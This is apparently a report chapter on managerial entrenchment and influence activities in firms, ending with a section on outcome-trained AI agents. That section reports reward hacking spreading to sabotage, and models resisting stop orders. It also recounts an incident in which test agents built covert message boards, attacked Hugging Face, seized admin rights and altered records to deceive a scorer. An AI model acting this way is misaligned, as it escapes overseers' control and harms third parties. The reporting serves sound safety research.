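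Coles and colleagues controlled for how long the chief executive had been in office, which removes part of this problem, but not for everything the executive had achieved in earlier years. A better comparison would use boards that became more co-opted for reasons unrelated to the executive's success.

In 2002, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began requiring a majority of directors to be independent, and companies that fell short tended to appoint new independent directors. Because these directors joined after the chief executive, co-option rose whether she had performed well or badly, which created something close to a natural experiment. Co-option was still associated with higher pay for the chief executive. Dismissals were also less responsive to poor returns, but this result was only marginally significant, and the effect on capital spending was indistinguishable from zero.

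This suggests that some of the extra pay does not reflect proven ability. However, the estimated effect on pay was nearly four times as large as in the original comparison, a reason for caution about its size. The rules also reduced chief executives' direct role in nominating directors, so the new directors may have owed them less than co-opted directors usually do.

Several years of worsening results can also help distinguish trust from entrenchment. Trust should fade as the evidence accumulates, and an independent board should become stricter again. Pan and others, cited by Coles and colleagues, found that the stock market reacted less favorably to a company's acquisitions the longer its chief executive had been in office, and that this decline was related to her control of the board. That looks more like entrenchment than trust, although the best opportunities may also come early in an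 executive's tenure.

Shleifer and Vishny cite research showing that a company's share price can jump when an executive dies unexpectedly. Their theory explains why the board might still have been right to keep him. A dismissed executive can take loyal customers and employees with him, whereas if he dies, the company probably keeps many of them and no longer has to pay him. A fall in the share price would instead suggest that he had been worth more to shareholders than he cost.

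Some job protection may be good for shareholders even if the chief executive has not earned it. A chief executive who expects to keep her job may be more willing to learn skills useful only at her company, or to begin a risky project that will take years to pay off. Coles and colleagues found preliminary evidence that companies where such skills matter were worth more when their boards were more co-opted. In a later survey, Karpoff and Wittry report that the costs and benefits of takeover defences vary between companies and over a company's life.

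Leniency after failure can also be reasonable. *Managerial Legacies and Entrenchment* presents a model in which a departing manager leaves behind projects that affect the company's results for years. The board then cannot tell how much the next manager contributed to those results, so it is harder to reward her for performance. It may do better to keep the old manager and give him new share options. An outsider would see a failed executive escaping punishment, but the directors might be acting entirely in the shareholders' interest.

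Boards may be able to reduce entrenchment by openly offering managers protection. Shleifer and Vishny suggest that a generous severance payment, or some insulation from rivals for the job, would give a manager less reason to make herself indispensable. In the railroad example, the larger upgrade cost shareholders $25 million and earned the chief executive about $0.5 million after the loss on her own shares. Shareholders would save money by promising her considerably more than $0.5 million to build the smaller one, as long as the directors could tell the two upgrades apart.

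## Employees who court evaluators and withhold information

A chief executive who helps choose her directors can pick people who will judge her kindly. Most employees have no say in who judges them, but they can try to please that person or share only information that helps them. Economists use the term "influence activities" for effort spent on swaying a decision-maker instead of on the organization's work.

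Milgrom and Roberts (1988) gave the standard account in *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations*. They started from the fact that the people who know most about a decision often have a personal stake in it. Head office needs information from its managers to decide which warehouse to enlarge, and each manager wants the money for her own site. She therefore has a reason to exaggerate what her site needs, leave out whatever counts against it and spend time with the people who will decide. Even an honest and clever boss faces this problem, because he still has to rely on her for information.

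### Why a boss cannot refuse to listen

Milgrom and Roberts (1990) assume that organizations ignore or punish lobbying wherever that works, and explain why it often doesn't. Suppose two warehouse managers want the same regional post, and head office promises to promote whoever ships more. One ships more, while the other spends her afternoons on a logistics course and on presentations to the directors. By the end of the year the orders have already shipped, so head office gains nothing more from them by keeping its promise. It does gain by choosing whoever now looks better qualified, so it promotes the second manager, and anyone who expects this will take the course too.

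Head office announced a reward for results but kept the right to decide later, so it ended up rewarding credentials. Soviet planners similarly could not credibly promise to leave a target unchanged after a good year.

Lobbying uses up working time and makes decisions worse. A boss who knows that every manager exaggerates by a fifth can correct for it, but the US Congress can't do this with military budgets because it can't tell how much of a request comes from rivalry between the services, an officer's career plans or real worry about national security.

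According to the 1988 essay, an organization can respond in three ways. It can restrict who takes part in a decision or has access to the decision maker, change its criteria so that productive work counts for more, or pay people directly for the work it wants. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that an efficient organization always starts with the first two and uses pay only as a last resort.

Part of the reason may be that head office loses little from a small change of criteria. If it gives slightly more weight to shipments, its choice changes only when the two candidates are almost equally suited to the post. A bonus for shipments costs more, because head office has to compensate both managers for the added risk. In this theory, as in Niskanen's, pay for results is an expensive remedy for the problem.

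Milgrom (1988) argued in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design* that a boss should have the least discretion over decisions that matter a great deal to employees but hardly at all to the organization. For example, if a fixed rota sets who works over Christmas, employees have nobody to lobby.

Whole organizations can follow the same principle. Milgrom and Roberts cite large Japanese firms, which promoted people mainly by seniority and kept pay differences within an age group small, so that employees could take part in decisions with little to gain from slanting them. Some universities require each school to live on its own income, so schools gain less by complaining that another school gets more. But a firm that promotes by seniority sometimes promotes the wrong person, and a boss who won't take calls from his managers misses things he needs to know.

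Lobbying may also have helped destroy a results-based pay system. In late 1980 Tenneco, then the largest American conglomerate, bought Houston Oil and Minerals, which paid its key people large bonuses linked to production. Tenneco meant to run the company as an independent subsidiary, but one of its executives said Tenneco had to apply the same pay standard to everyone. Within a year Houston had lost 34 per cent of its managers and a quarter of its exploration staff. Milgrom and Roberts suspect that employees elsewhere in Tenneco envied Houston's pay, or that executives saw a chance to cut it. They had no direct evidence of lobbying, and for a long time most of the support for the theory came from stories like this one.

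### Two supervisors and one evaluation

A large experiment among Chinese civil servants provided a much better test. Two provinces had hired college graduates on two-year contracts as clerks, teachers and nurses in rural townships. Most of the recruits wanted a permanent post afterwards, and about 40 per cent got one. Each recruit had two supervisors of equal rank, a Communist Party leader and an administrative leader. Both assigned work, but only one evaluated the recruit, and his opinion counted heavily in the decision about a permanent post. A recruit could please him by working hardest on the tasks he had assigned, or by making his tea and collecting his children from school.

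For *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, de Janvry, He and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned all 3,785 recruits, spread over 788 townships, to one of two schemes in September 2017. In both, one of each recruit's two supervisors was randomly chosen as the evaluator. Two-thirds of the recruits learned at the start which one (the revealed scheme). The others learned only that each supervisor had a 50 per cent chance of being the evaluator (the masked scheme). The researchers did not tell the supervisors which of them had been chosen.

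An invented example shows why this should matter. Suppose that an hour of general work, such as helping villagers to claim benefits, raises a recruit's score with both supervisors by 1 point. An hour on one supervisor's favourite project raises her score with him by 1.5 points and does nothing for her score with the other. If she knows that he will evaluate her, she should work on his project. If she doesn't know which of them will, and both are equally likely, an hour on his project adds only 0.75 points on average, so general work is the better choice. Under the masked scheme, she would do better to court him only if an hour on his project raised her score with him by more than 2 points. With three possible evaluators, it would have to raise it by more than 3.

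The following June, both supervisors and up to five randomly chosen colleagues scored each recruit from 1 to 7. The colleagues answered anonymously, and their opinions had no effect on the recruit's career.

In the revealed scheme, the gap between the two supervisors' scores shifted by 0.31 points depending on which of them was the evaluator. This implies that the evaluator scored the recruit about 0.16 points higher than the other supervisor did. Because the evaluator was chosen at random, the two supervisors' scores should otherwise have been the same on average. In the masked scheme, the evaluator's score did not differ significantly from the other supervisor's.

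The masked scheme also seems to have improved the recruits' work.

| Measure | Average in the sample | Change under the masked scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' score (1–7) | 5.23 | +0.22 |
| Colleagues who would recommend a permanent post | 87% | +3.5 percentage points |
| Evaluator's score (1–7) | 5.19 | +0.05 |
| Other supervisor's score (1–7) | 5.11 | +0.22 |
| Monthly pay, all recruits (yuan) | 2,104 | +49 |
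| Monthly pay, nurses (yuan) | 1,852 | +116 |

The change in the evaluator's score was not statistically significant, and the result for nurses, based on only 193 people, fell just short of the usual threshold. The rise in colleagues' scores was about as large as the gap between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. Pay is a useful check because basic salaries were fixed, so any difference came from bonuses, such as those for attendance and overtime. For the nurses, the difference in pay was equivalent to nearly six extra night shifts a month.

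Evaluators gave recruits about the same scores whether or not the recruits knew who was evaluating them. Recruits who courted their evaluator had therefore given up general work that would have pleased him about as much and everyone else more.

### What the recruits did to please their evaluators

Much of the courting that de Janvry and colleagues could detect was real work directed at the evaluator. In the revealed scheme, recruits were 7 percentage points more likely to name a supervisor's task as their most important if he was their evaluator. They also improved more in the areas their evaluator cared about. Supervisors' own accounts of the tasks they assigned showed no such difference, so the recruits had probably changed their priorities themselves.

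Flattery and personal favours are harder to observe. Recruits who knew who their evaluator was were 3 percentage points more likely to name relations with their supervisors as the hardest part of the job. Evaluators also scored recruits from their own home county 0.19 points higher, but only in the revealed scheme. This advantage seems to have come from the recruits, who perhaps found the evaluator easier to approach. A supervisor who simply preferred people from home would have favoured them in both schemes, since he knew where they came from either way. Colleagues also noticed a difference between the supervisors. In the revealed scheme, they picked the evaluator 57 per cent of the time when guessing which supervisor would be more positive, according to *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (De Janvry, He and colleagues, 2022), a summary of an earlier version of the study.

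Some supervisors might have become kinder or more demanding after learning that they were the evaluators. But about two-thirds of the supervisors asked in the revealed scheme had not known their role until they finished scoring, and the evaluator's advantage was almost the same among them. About a quarter of the recruits dropped out, mostly because they or their supervisors changed jobs, and dropout rates were similar in the two schemes.

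Concealing which supervisor will evaluate the recruit is an easy addition to Milgrom and Roberts's remedies, since both supervisors can still talk to her and judge her as they like. But it requires at least two people who can judge her about equally well. If one supervisor knows her work much better than the other, the organization may do better to name him as the evaluator and tolerate some courting.

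### An opinion is not a measured result

The provinces relied on supervisors' opinions of these recruits because they could not measure most of the recruits' work. The permanent post was a reward for a supervisor's good opinion, so the experiment shows how people behave when they know whose opinion counts. It does not show that paying people for measured results makes them court anyone.

If anything, the bonuses suggest the opposite. When courting became less useful, recruits earned more from the small part of their job that was measured, so the two kinds of reward were competing for the same hours. A larger bonus for night shifts might therefore have reduced the courting. The researchers did not vary the bonuses, so this is a guess, but it fits the theory, in which employees have nobody to persuade when a reward follows automatically from a measured result.

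Real measures are rarely that automatic, because somebody still has to choose the target, hand out the resources and decide what counts. The Finnish factories that wanted to know which numbers to put into Ahlstrom's planning model were trying to influence such a decision. Paying for results may therefore lead employees to court the person who sets the terms instead of the person who judges the work. Uncertainty could help here too. De Janvry and colleagues cite theoretical work by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which an unpredictable payment rule reduces the gaming of objective measures. A manager who doesn't know which of six tasks head office will measure this year cannot safely neglect any of them.

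It is also unclear how much influence the recruits gained. A recruit who had courted her supervisor might still have benefited from his goodwill if the province had abolished evaluations, but the study did not measure whether that goodwill lasted. A permanent post is a more solid gain because it protects her from removal. Each extra point from the evaluator was associated with a 7 percentage point higher chance of getting one, so the evaluator's 0.16-point advantage corresponds to an increase of only about one percentage point.

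### Spare capacity, bad news and useful knowledge

Milgrom and Roberts expected employees to distort information and to withhold it from their superiors and from one another. Employees may withhold quite different kinds of information. Suppose the warehouse manager could ship 1,200 orders a day but tells head office that her limit is 1,000. She also hasn't mentioned that she lost a large customer last month, or told the other sites that she has found a faster way to load vans.

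Like Soviet factory directors, she hides her capacity so that head office will not raise her target, and a credible promise to leave the target alone should remove that reason. The promise would not affect her reason for hiding the lost customer, which is to protect her job or a reward she expects. Sharing the loading method might do her no harm, and perhaps nobody has asked her about it.

Withholding each kind of information could bring her influence. If she hides spare capacity, she can use it for favours. Hiding a failure postpones scrutiny, and keeping a method to herself makes her harder to replace. But evidence that employees withhold one kind of information doesn't show that they withhold the others, and researchers have had to use very different methods to study them.

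### Do managers delay bad news?

Outsiders cannot see what a company's managers know but have not disclosed, so Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, looked for evidence in share prices. Suppose managers learn four pieces of good news, each worth 1 per cent of the share price, and release each one as it arrives. By the official announcement only the last piece is new, and the price rises by 1 per cent. If they learn four equally important pieces of bad news and hold them back until they have to disclose them, the price falls by 4 per cent at once. So if managers delay bad news but not good news, share prices should fall more after bad news than they rise after good news. Kothari and colleagues found this pattern and concluded that managers, on average, delay bad news.

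The inference is reasonable but indirect. Investors may believe bad news more readily, since a manager has little reason to invent it. Some bad news, such as a lost lawsuit, also arrives all at once and would cause a large fall in the share price even if managers announced it immediately.

Bao, Kim, Mian and Su (2019), in *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?*, report that other studies have disagreed about whether managers generally withhold bad news. They used short selling as a different indicator. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less, so an unusual amount of short selling suggests that a company has bad news it has not published. Companies with more of this unexplained short selling disclosed less bad news in their earnings forecasts and regulatory filings. This supports the idea that managers withhold bad news, although short sellers might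 also be drawn to companies because they are secretive.

These findings do little to explain why managers wait. A manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's share price has an obvious reason to wait, but so does one on a fixed salary who is afraid of being dismissed. Others may want to check the figures first, or hope to fix the problem before anyone hears of it.

Delaying bad news even briefly can bring lasting influence if a decision is made in the meantime. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, directors give way to a chief executive whose results look good. If a board seat opens in March and she can hold back a bad result until April, she may get a friendly director who will still be there years later. The companies that stopped publishing their foreign earnings and then expanded abroad at lower margins may have benefited similarly from withholding information for much longer.

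### Why sales staff did not share what they knew

Knowledge is easier to study than bad news, because researchers can get people to talk and see whether anything improves. In *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020) did this at a large sales call centre, where they paired each agent with a randomly chosen partner. Some pairs held short, structured meetings to ask each other for sales advice. Others had no meetings but could earn a reward for increasing their joint sales. A further group had both the meetings and the reward.

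If agents had been guarding their methods to stay ahead of their colleagues, the joint reward should have led them to share, because each now gained from the other's sales. Sales rose while the reward lasted but fell back afterwards. Agents who had learned a better way to sell should have kept selling more, so these pairs had probably just worked harder. Sandvik and colleagues found that the meetings raised average sales by more than 15 per cent, and that the gain lasted at least 20 weeks after the experiment. Adding the reward to the meetings made little further difference.

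Agents with high-performing partners gained the most. Those partners evidently explained their methods when asked, even though they had the most to lose by sharing them and, in the pairs without a joint reward, earned nothing from their colleague's improvement.

So the main obstacle seems to have been the difficulty of asking. In his commentary on the study, Bounds (2020), a specialist in knowledge management, identifies two difficulties, setting up a meeting and knowing whom to ask. Sitting near each other may not be enough to overcome either. In Tulane University's *Is working remotely an obstacle to knowledge exchange?* (2020), Sandvik says that open-plan offices and shared spaces don't always get people to exchange what they know, and that managers have to step in deliberately.

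The study covered one sales company, and the researchers were cautious about applying the result elsewhere. One agent's better sales technique need not hurt a colleague. But the two warehouse managers want the same regional post, so whatever helps one hurts the other, and Milgrom and Roberts's prediction that employees will withhold information from each other is more plausible there.

The result is also a reason for caution in identifying entrenchment. A manager may be the only person who understands the stock system without having deliberately kept it to herself. Head office can check this fairly easily by sending someone to ask her how it works.

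## AI agents trained on outcomes

An AI agent, like the manager whom nobody has asked about her stock system, can gain influence without a general tendency to gather it. Suppose an agent that keeps a warehouse's stock records gives itself permission to edit the payroll. Its prompt may have included an instruction to get as much access as it could. The test set-up may have made the task impossible without that permission. Or its training may have rewarded similar steps so often that it now takes them even when the prompt is ordinary and the task doesn't require them.

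Researchers can tell these explanations apart by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. Rewriting a prompt takes far fewer resources than retraining a model, so there is much more evidence about prompts and set-ups than about training.

### Text games and written answers

An early test was the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan and colleagues published in 2023. An AI agent plays through text-based stories by choosing actions from a menu and earns a reward when it reaches one of a story's goals. The benchmark also scores how the agent reached the goal. According to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), the benchmark's measure of power adds up physical energy, money, effects on other characters' well-being and social influence, averaged over several games. An agent can therefore get a high power score by making money even if it loses all its friends.

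*AI Deception* (2023), a research survey, reports that in story-based games, agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical guardrails were the best at reaching their goals and also behaved unethically most often. Training on reward explains the agents' choices, but what earns the reward depends on the story. Some stories reward influence itself, such as taking a throne, while in others, such as a search for treasure, allies may be only a means to the reward. An average over many stories combines both kinds, so it cannot show whether rewarding a result unrelated to influence leads to power-seeking.

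*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) tests whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals, which are goals that are useful for almost any purpose, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources. Its 76 prompts cover evading shutdown, hacking, making copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. Comparing different models on such a test gives weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because the models also differ in size, data and safety training.

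Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, reduced this problem by following one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training, using versions its developers had saved along the way and published. The model learned first to imitate example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through outcome-based reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. At each stage, it answered the same 76 prompts, and another model judged whether the answers showed instrumental behaviour.

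| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental (of 76) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise in the rate of instrumental answers, followed by a decline. Much of the rise came before the outcome-based training started. During the first 450 steps of that training, the rate moved between 34 and 46 per cent without a clear trend, so the peak at step 200 may be due to chance. The evidence for the later decline is stronger, since 13 prompts stopped producing instrumental answers between the imitation stage and the final model, and only 3 started to. The rate also fell in a larger version of the model, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent, although they tested that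 version only at the start and end of its training.

Some of the prompts lead the model towards the behaviour. One is a question about how the model would deal with climate sceptics at a conference, including any steps that people might not immediately notice. Prompts like this partly explain why the rates were high, but not why they changed, because the prompts stayed the same throughout.

The fall may partly reflect how the study measured it. Alparslan and colleagues cut off each answer at 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. If the later versions reasoned at greater length, the judge may have seen less of their final proposals. A second judge agreed with the first on only 69 per cent of answers on average, and on 55 per cent at step 200. The study also had no comparison model given the same amount of further training without outcome rewards, and it assessed written plans to acquire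 resources rather than actual acquisition.

Still, the result is evidence against the claim that rewarding outcomes always makes a model more inclined to seek power. Alparslan and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because a model rewarded by a mathematics or code checker has little direct incentive to acquire resources. Similarly, the manager in the warehouse example would gain nothing from ten spare workers if her bonus depended only on solving equations.

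### When cheating earns the reward

Outcome-based training may matter more when the model can earn the reward by cheating. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which is the same as gaming a measure. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied whether it spreads to other behaviour, using programming tasks from the company's real training that a model could pass without solving. Models that learned to cheat on these tasks also became more willing to cooperate with malicious users and to sabotage code, although nobody had rewarded them for either.

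Anthropic reduced the spread by preventing the cheating, by making safety training more varied, and by inoculation prompting, which adds a statement to the training prompt that cheating is acceptable on these tasks. The model still learns to cheat, but it is less likely to associate cheating with disobedience.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the main result with a simple open-source training environment. Across four or five training runs per condition, reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on other tests. Inoculation prompting reduced this misalignment, as did using environments that were harder to cheat in. The study also examined whether first training models on invented documents would inoculate them. Tests suggested that the models had absorbed the belief these documents conveyed, but reward hacking still made them more misaligned.

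Training explains the spread here, since the behaviour changed when the experimenters changed the training. But models in the harder-to-cheat environments were also trained on outcomes, so the problem was rewarding cheating, not rewarding outcomes in general. Results from inoculation prompting also show that two models can be rewarded for the same cheating and still acquire different dispositions, depending on how the cheating was described in the prompt.

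These experiments are only indirectly about influence. One test in *Shallow Beliefs* involved disrupting a monitor, which could weaken supervision, but a general rise in misaligned behaviour does not mean that a model is gathering resources. A model with a low misalignment score after one of the remedies may also still be misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide misalignment, which then reappears in particular contexts.

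### Seven models as system administrators

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put each of seven models in charge of an isolated Linux computer, with real permissions, and gave it ten tasks in a row, such as creating a user account that can only read log files. A model could finish a task and stop, or it could also give itself permanent administrator rights. Another model then judged whether the first model had gone beyond what the task needed.

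The judge flagged 51 of 2,800 completed attempts, or 1.82 per cent, as power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of these. After correcting for the judge's errors, Azarm and colleagues put the rate for each model between 0 and 5.6 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, and they attribute some of its flagged behaviour to a misunderstanding. It could see the names of later tasks and sometimes started on them without instructions.

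The prompt had a large effect when it included explicit instructions to seek power. Azarm and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, expand its role and keep going despite signals to stop, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs. This shows that the judge could detect obvious cases, but it doesn't show whether the judge would detect subtle ones.

In some runs, the prompt included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of its tests, but this had no such effect. The judge flagged 1 per cent of attempts when the threat was the only added pressure and 2 per cent when there was no added pressure. With 700 attempts in each condition, that is about 7 cases against 14, too few to conclude that the threat reduced power-seeking.

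The judge seemed to flag more attempts when tasks were harder. It flagged 8.7 per cent of attempts that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1 per cent of those that took five or fewer. Longer attempts were still flagged more often when Azarm and colleagues compared attempts at the same task, although the pattern was clear in only two of the models individually. An agent that takes more turns also has more chances to do something the judge will flag.

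Cheating and power-seeking did not go together. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 had by far the highest scores for gaming their tests, but their corrected power-seeking rates were only 0.3 per cent and 1.5 per cent respectively. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the lowest scores for gaming. Seven models are too few to establish a general pattern, but these results support treating gaming a measure and gathering influence as separate problems.

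Some models also resisted an order to stop, which Azarm and colleagues counted separately from power-seeking. During the work, the model received a message with a prearranged code telling it to abandon its task because of a security problem. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these messages, usually on the grounds that somebody was trying to trick it. This resistance could be a form of entrenchment, but it could also be caution about attackers. The order arrived as an ordinary user message, and an attacker could easily shut down an AI agent that obeyed every such message.

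The low rates of power-seeking are useful evidence but do not show that outcome-based training is harmless. Azarm and colleagues varied the prompts but not the training, and developers also train such models to behave safely. Each task allowed at most 25 turns, and the judge ignored routine use of administrator rights. Later in 2026, newer models working for days on much harder tasks behaved very differently.

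### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents at once, each supposed to work alone in an isolated environment. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

Some of the agents found a way to use a shared software service as a message board. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model, which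 OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to its public model GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

The first message on the board was a request for help with an impossible task. Within days, agents were assigning work to one another, setting deadlines and vetoing conflicting actions. One agent with a large computing budget sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with that agent.

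The agents also obtained passwords, internet access and administrator rights. Unlike a cheated test score, these count as influence, because they would still have been useful if OpenAI had abandoned the test the next day.

METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automated scorer worked, not at stealing answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out the answers the test would accept. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer would check how they had obtained those answers, so they looked for ways to make an illegitimate answer look legitimate. OpenAI had not included this check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the answer it already had.

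At least 20 per cent of the agents whose records METR examined showed a clear interest in altering those records, and about 7 per cent had made small alterations. In the cases METR saw, the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the scorer, not people.

The investigation had serious limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They reviewed about 1,300 records, most of them extremely long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although the model had taken part in the incident. METR warns that this reliance may have made the account of the agents' reasoning too charitable.

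### A way to score, or a wider tendency

The attack looks like an attempt to gain influence that helps produce the result. The agents sought access because it might help them pass the test, much as Soviet directors cultivated suppliers because they needed steel to meet the plan. OpenAI's technical report on the incident supports this reading. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved were 22 per cent of the 898 tasks, but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. By those figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved.

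If the agents had valued influence for its own sake, the difficulty of their tasks should have mattered less. The behaviour of the agent with the large computing budget also suggests that access was a means to an end. This agent assigned some of the work in the attack, though it was not one of the main coordinators. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs that agents were told to exploit in the test. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, but its record ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget.

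However, the comparison between solved and unsolved tasks does not control for running time. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, while one with an impossible task keeps running and has much more time to find the message board. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. A better test would keep agents running after they had secured a full score, with extra access still available. If they went on collecting permissions, the pursuit of a higher score could not explain it.

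Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks so that other agents could learn about the scorer. An agent concerned only with its own score would not usually do this, but many of these agents had concluded that seeing the answer had already spoiled their attempts, so they had little to lose. METR also found that the agents were generally inclined to help each other, which is different from a tendency to gather influence.

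Requests from other agents probably had an effect too. OpenAI instructed each agent to use only the intended weakness in its target, so the original prompt did not ask for an attack on another company. Once the agents reached the board, however, they received assignments that they may have treated as instructions. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active there joined the attack, even though they recognized in their reasoning that it was out of scope. At least one agent judged another agent's activity malicious and decided not to take part, according to a case quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

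### What OpenAI's training had rewarded

METR did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour, but OpenAI did, and found that its training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour by mistake. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself full control of the computer, changed the time and was also rewarded.

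The second case comes close to rewarding influence directly. Taking control of the computer made the score possible, although the score did not depend on how much of it the agent controlled. All of this happened within a single episode. OpenAI found that such probing of the surrounding systems became more common during one of the research model's training runs. Unauthorized communication between agents stayed about as common overall, but the more serious kinds rose sharply.

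OpenAI thinks the communication began with legitimate training. It had taught its models to divide up work using an official collaboration tool, and some then began to collaborate without it. Agents had already used the shared service as a message board during training in May. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the service with a fresh copy, which erased the old messages, but agents had built new boards by 8 July.

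A reset therefore doesn't necessarily leave an AI agent with nothing. The agents lost the messages, but the research model had already trained while a board was available and may have learned to look for one. The shared service also let agents build on each other's work during the test, even though each was supposed to start alone. A reset prevents accumulation only if it covers everything the agents can write to.

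OpenAI's account is plausible, but it comes from the company's own review of old training records. OpenAI did not train a second model without the mistaken rewards to see whether the behaviour disappeared. More capable models may also probe their surroundings more successfully even if nobody rewards them for it.

The effects of any disposition left by training also depended heavily on the instructions and software the model ran with. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the company used the instructions and software from its public products instead of the simpler ones it uses for research.

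### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of outcome-based training on how much an AI agent acquires. Such an experiment could train identical copies of one model on the same tasks, rewarding some copies for results and teaching the others to imitate successful attempts. The researchers would screen out attempts in which the agent took unnecessary access, so that neither group learned this behaviour from its examples or from mistaken rewards.

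Both groups would then do new tasks in an environment with spare permissions, computing power and private information. These resources would help the agent succeed in half of the tasks and be useless in the other half. If the copies trained on results took more only when it helped, they would resemble the Soviet director who keeps steel to meet his plan. If they also took more when it was useless, training would have given them a broader disposition to accumulate resources. The experiment would need several training runs of each kind, because models trained the same way can behave differently.

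Developers are best placed to do this, since they have the models, the training tasks and the records. METR has called for outside researchers to investigate incidents in a similar way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that one of METR's questions is whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs that reinforced it. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

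## How rewards shape a manager and a trained model

Tracing an AI agent's misbehaviour to a training run makes sense only if past rewards can have a lasting effect on the agent. Most of the evidence about people doesn't address whether rewards have lasting effects on them.

A warehouse manager who hires only because the pay scale favours large departments is responding to an incentive, and she stops when the scale changes. A manager who has been rewarded for hiring for years may instead do it out of habit, and continue under the new scale or at another company. Another possibility is selection, in which the company promotes people who were already inclined to hoard staff.

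Selection can make a behavior more common among an organization's senior managers even if no individual changes how they behave. Suppose that 20 of 100 junior managers hoard staff. The spare staff help these managers hit their targets, so each has a 60 per cent chance of promotion, against 30 per cent for everyone else. Twelve hoarders and 24 others are promoted, so a third of the middle managers are hoarders. With the same chances at the next step, about seven from each group are promoted, and half of the senior managers are hoarders.

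The studies of pay and evaluation in earlier sections mostly found that people responded to incentives. Executives with sales bonuses bought fewer companies when a falling dollar had already brought the sales target closer, and the Chinese recruits favoured a supervisor's tasks when they knew he would evaluate them. Habits would not have changed so quickly. But researchers look for quick changes, because a new rule lets them clearly compare behaviour before and after. If a habit outlasted the old rule, the new rule would seem to them to have had no effect.

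The concern with AI agents is mainly something like habit. Developers usually stop scoring a model before customers use it, so anything it still does because of past scores is a disposition.

### Do managers take their habits with them?

If managers form lasting habits, these should follow them from one employer to the next. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, looked for this in large American companies between 1969 and 1999. They found slightly over 500 top executives who had each spent at least three years at two or more companies. For each kind of decision, such as how many acquisitions a company made in a year, they estimated

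*y* = α + γ + β*X* + *m* + ε

where *y* is the company's decision that year, α covers whatever affected all companies in that year, γ is what is permanently different about this company, and *X* is its current circumstances, such as size and profitability. The term *m* belongs to the individual manager and is the same at each of her companies, while ε is everything else.

Without *m*, the term for individual managers, the equation accounted for 25 per cent of the variation in the number of acquisitions. Adding chief executives raised this to 28 per cent, and finance chiefs and other top executives raised it further, to 36 per cent. Adding managers made much less difference for companies' reliance on debt, where the figure rose from 39 to 41 per cent.

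Acquisitions are the most relevant of these decisions because they enlarge what an executive controls. The managers who bought more companies also spent less on research and on their existing businesses. These managers were not obviously wasteful, since companies run by less acquisitive managers tended to perform worse.

Bertrand and Schoar did not claim that the managers caused these differences, because companies do not choose their managers at random. A board that has decided to expand may hire a manager known for buying companies. It may even misread her record if she just happened to be at her last company during a wave of acquisitions.

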